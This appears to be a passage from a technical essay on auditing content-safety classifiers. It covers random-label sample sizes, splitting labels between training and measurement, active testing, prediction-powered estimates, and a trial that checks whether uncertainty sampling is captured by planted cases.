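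*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that if experts label only cases inside a selected group, their labels can't put any useful limit on how many harmful cases the company missed without further assumptions. The labels would be identical whether none or all of the cases outside the group were harmful.

Pinterest avoids the gap by adding a small constant to every item's risk score, so even low-scoring content can be selected. It then samples items at random in proportion to views and risk, which found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise, because the few low-scoring items chosen get very large weights. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval around the estimate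 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged.

The number of random labels a company needs depends on the rate it wants to rule out. These figures from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that experts find no harm in the sample and make no mistakes:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Ruling out 200 or more unseen cases among the 99,000 would take nearly 1,500 labels, or about five weeks at 300 a week. Choosing cases more cleverly can't reduce that number very far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a lower limit on the number of labels needed by any method that is valid wherever the harm lies, even one that adapts after every label. With a 5% chance of each kind of error, the limit is about 450 labels in this example.

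### Dividing labels between training and measurement

The best cases for measuring the overall rate are mostly not the best ones for training. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey sampling, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. If 20% of the borderline cases and 0.1% of the others are harmful, it would put about 23 of the 200 labels near the threshold and 177 elsewhere, almost the reverse of the 150–50 split. (*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating language models.)

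*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* recommends budgeting separately for actively selected training labels and representative test labels, and reporting the split. It found that studies almost never count the cost of test labels, so they report larger savings than a company with no existing test set would see.

The company can base the split on the decision it has to make, though no formula gives the right answer. With 1,000 labels, it might spend 300 on random allowed cases, 100 on random blocked cases and 600 on training. The 300 allowed cases could rule out a miss rate of 1% among allowed cases, which may be enough for a common self-harm signal but not for weapons requests, where the company has to admit that it has no tight estimate of the total.

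The two sets must also stay separate. If the company retrains a classifier on the misses from a random audit, it can't use that audit to certify the new version. It can reuse the old labels for training, but it needs a fresh sample to test the result. Even choosing among several versions by their audit results makes the audit less independent, unless the company planned for that comparison.

### Stretching a small random sample

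Active testing chooses test cases where the model is likely to be wrong, then weights them to correct the bias this selection introduces. Kossen and colleagues use a second model to predict the errors and give every case a minimum chance of selection. On image tasks, their method needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random testing to reach the same precision.

The second model matters for choosing which cases to label because the classifier can't be relied on to predict its own confident mistakes. In one experiment, choosing cases by the tested model's uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, while using a simpler model of a different type did best. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that the second model can be smaller than the one under test and doesn't need updating after each label.

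Mutual information suits training but did worse than entropy for testing, because it excludes irreducible uncertainty. Cases on which experts will always disagree still add to the measured error.

Model predictions can also enter the estimate directly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, predict a label for every case, then use expert labels to correct the average prediction:

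estimate = average prediction + average weighted error of the predictions

In the second term, cases without an expert label count as zero, and each labelled case's error is divided by that case's chance of being selected for labelling. If every case has the same chance, the method is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a strong model marks 300 of the 99,000 cases as harmful. Experts label 1,000 cases at random and find four harmful ones. The model had marked three of those four and no others in the sample. The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 396 harmful cases. The combined method starts with the model's 300 and adds 99 for the one miss in 1,000, which gives 399. The standard error falls from about 200 cases to about 100, because only the model's mistakes add sampling noise.

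With 50 random labels instead of 1,000, the sample might include none of the model's mistakes. The formula would then give an estimate of 300 harmful cases with a standard error of zero, even though the model could be missing thousands. Predictions can reduce the number of random labels needed, but the sample must still be large enough to show how often the predictions are wrong.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found a real example in credit card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. With about 3,560 labels, 95% intervals from three methods that used predictions to choose cases contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The three methods fell short even though each spread half of its selection probability evenly over the pool.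 Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of the frauds with very low predicted probabilities produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

Fraud was about three times as common in that data as suicidal signs are in ChatGPT messages, so a safety team should expect at least as much trouble. On seven datasets with more common outcomes, the intervals were reliable, and the new method beat uniform sampling on five. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) reduces the harm from noisy uncertainty scores by learning a smoother labelling rule, but no rule can create the missing positive examples. For rare harms, the exact confidence limit from a plain random sample is safer, though less impressive.

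### Good targeting or capture by planted cases

Four measures help show whether the selection rule found useful cases, which an estimate of the remaining harm doesn't show. An adversary or an accident can distort each measure.

| Measure | What suggests good targeting | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often experts reverse the classifier | More reversals than the scores predict | Planted harmless cases with alarming wording also produce reversals |
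| How often two experts agree | High agreement on cases the classifier found hard | Obvious filler produces high agreement, while real policy-boundary cases divide experts |
| Share of labels taken by each source | No source far above its share of a random sample | One adversary may use many accounts, and one hospital may have thousands of honest users |
| Gain over an equal number of random expert labels, on a fixed random test set | A repeated gain at the real threshold | The test set may contain almost no harmful cases or no recent attacks |

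The rate at which experts reverse blocks should be compared with the classifier's scores. If a company blocks every case scored at 1% or higher, experts should clear about 98% of the blocked cases scored at 2%. They should clear only about 40% of those scored at 60%, so a rate near 98% there would reveal a real error.

Agreement between experts is more useful when reported with how often they reverse the classifier's decision, because Cohen's kappa alone would favour easy cases. If two experts agree that the classifier was wrong, the label probably adds useful information, whether or not an adversary wrote the case. If they agree that it was right, the label may have added little. If they disagree, the case may lie on the policy boundary or be impossible for anyone to judge.

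A company can test whether one group has captured its expert labeling by checking whether the resulting corrections help anyone else. Suppose experts reverse 40 blocks in a batch, 35 of them from one group of linked accounts. The company retrains the classifier with and without those 35 labels and compares its decisions on traffic from unrelated accounts. If adding the labels also unblocks ordinary questions from nurses and students, they were useful despite their source. If it changes decisions only on near-copies of the group's own requests, the group has probably used up expert time for little benefit.

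The comparison with expert labels for randomly chosen examples is the most direct measure, because nearly any additional expert labels might improve a weak classifier. The comparison needs to be repeated, since *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* found that the reported performance of random sampling has varied by as much as 13% between studies using the same data and settings. The review also warns that a "99% fewer labels" result may come from a pool full of near-duplicates, where random sampling would also need few labels.

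### A trial that would answer the question

A company could test directly whether its selection method gives experts cases at the policy boundary or planted ones. It would start several copies of one classifier from the same labels and give each the same number of expert hours.

| Selection method | Ordinary pool | Pool with known planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Uncertainty sampling | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
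| Mixed selection with limits per source | Copy 5 | Copy 6 |

The arms should get equal expert hours rather than equal numbers of labels, because uncertain cases often take longer to judge. If a random case takes five minutes and an uncertain one takes ten, 50 hours produces 600 random labels or 300 uncertain ones. Comparing 300 labels from each arm would leave out half the random labels that experts could have produced in that time.

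A separate team would write the planted cases, keep a list of them, and vary how many there are and how much the writers know about the selection rule. The experts would see cases from all the arms in mixed order, without knowing which arm chose a case or whether it was planted. When two arms choose the same case, the experts need to label it only once, but the company should count the labeling time toward both arms.

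The classifiers need testing on both ordinary and adversarial traffic. For ordinary traffic, the company can run two finished classifiers on 100,000 fresh random messages and look only at those on which they disagree, since identical decisions can't affect which is better. If they disagree on 600, experts could label a random 200, and the company could count each label three times. This compares the classifiers on misses and false blocks, though it doesn't reveal harm that both miss.

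A random sample of traffic would contain too few harmful cases to measure recall. Distinguishing 80% recall from 90% takes about 200 harmful cases per classifier, or fewer if both classifiers are tested on the same cases. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, finding 200 would mean reading about 400,000 messages. The adversarial test set should therefore come from confirmed reports and from a team that did not help write the planted training cases. It also needs harmless lookalikes, so that a classifier can't score well by blocking everything.

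| Result for uncertainty sampling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Beats random choice in both pools | It finds useful cases even when some are planted |
| Beats random choice only in the ordinary pool | Planted cases capture too much expert time |
| Beats random choice in neither pool | The extra complexity isn't worth it for this classifier |
| Wins on ordinary traffic but loses on adversarial traffic | It corrects common mistakes while leaving disguised misuse undetected |

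Six arms of 50 hours each take as long as 1,800 verdicts at ten minutes a verdict. Testing might add another 1,000, for a total of more than nine weeks at 300 verdicts a week. A company with less time could leave out the mixed arm at first, or start by running the trial on a self-harm or cyber classifier. The result might not carry over to biology, but the trial would expose practical problems before it took up virologists' time.

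### When to stop or move the budget

The company should write its stopping rules before it sees the results. If it checks after every few labels and stops as soon as the numbers look good, it will sometimes stop because of luck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a valid alternative for choosing among versions that flag progressively fewer cases.

Suppose the company is considering thresholds of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and has set a limit on how much harm it will accept missing. It audits the lowest threshold first, because that one misses least. If that threshold passes, the company tests the next, continuing until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. It can use the full 5% error allowance for each test, because it can choose wrongly only if the first threshold that misses too much falsely passes. Certifying ten versions at once would take 528 labels per version to rule out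 a 1% rate, compared with 299 for a single version.

Rules for the training budget can be simpler. The numbers here are starting points that a company should adjust to its own pilot:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Active selection shows no clear gain over random labels for two rounds | Moves that money to random labels, searches or another classifier |
| Experts disagree on more than 30% of a batch | Pauses buying and finds out why |
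| One source takes five times its share of a random sample | Caps that source and checks its accounts |
| A random audit finds a confident miss | Confirms it with a second expert, then searches for similar cases |
| A fresh audit meets the target | Stops buying training labels but keeps auditing |

Expert labels can improve a classifier without producing a measured gain, for example when the test set is too small to show one. The company should decide in advance how large a gain would justify the cost and check that the test could detect it. If a five-point improvement would be worth 300 expert labels but the test can reliably detect only a ten-point one, two rounds without a measured gain aren't a good reason to stop.

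Teams also need to keep measuring after they meet the target. Dobi and colleagues run Pinterest's sample every day, and experts classify recurring violations as the result of unclear policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake. Depending on the cause, the experts next rewrite the policy, search for more cases or correct the labels.
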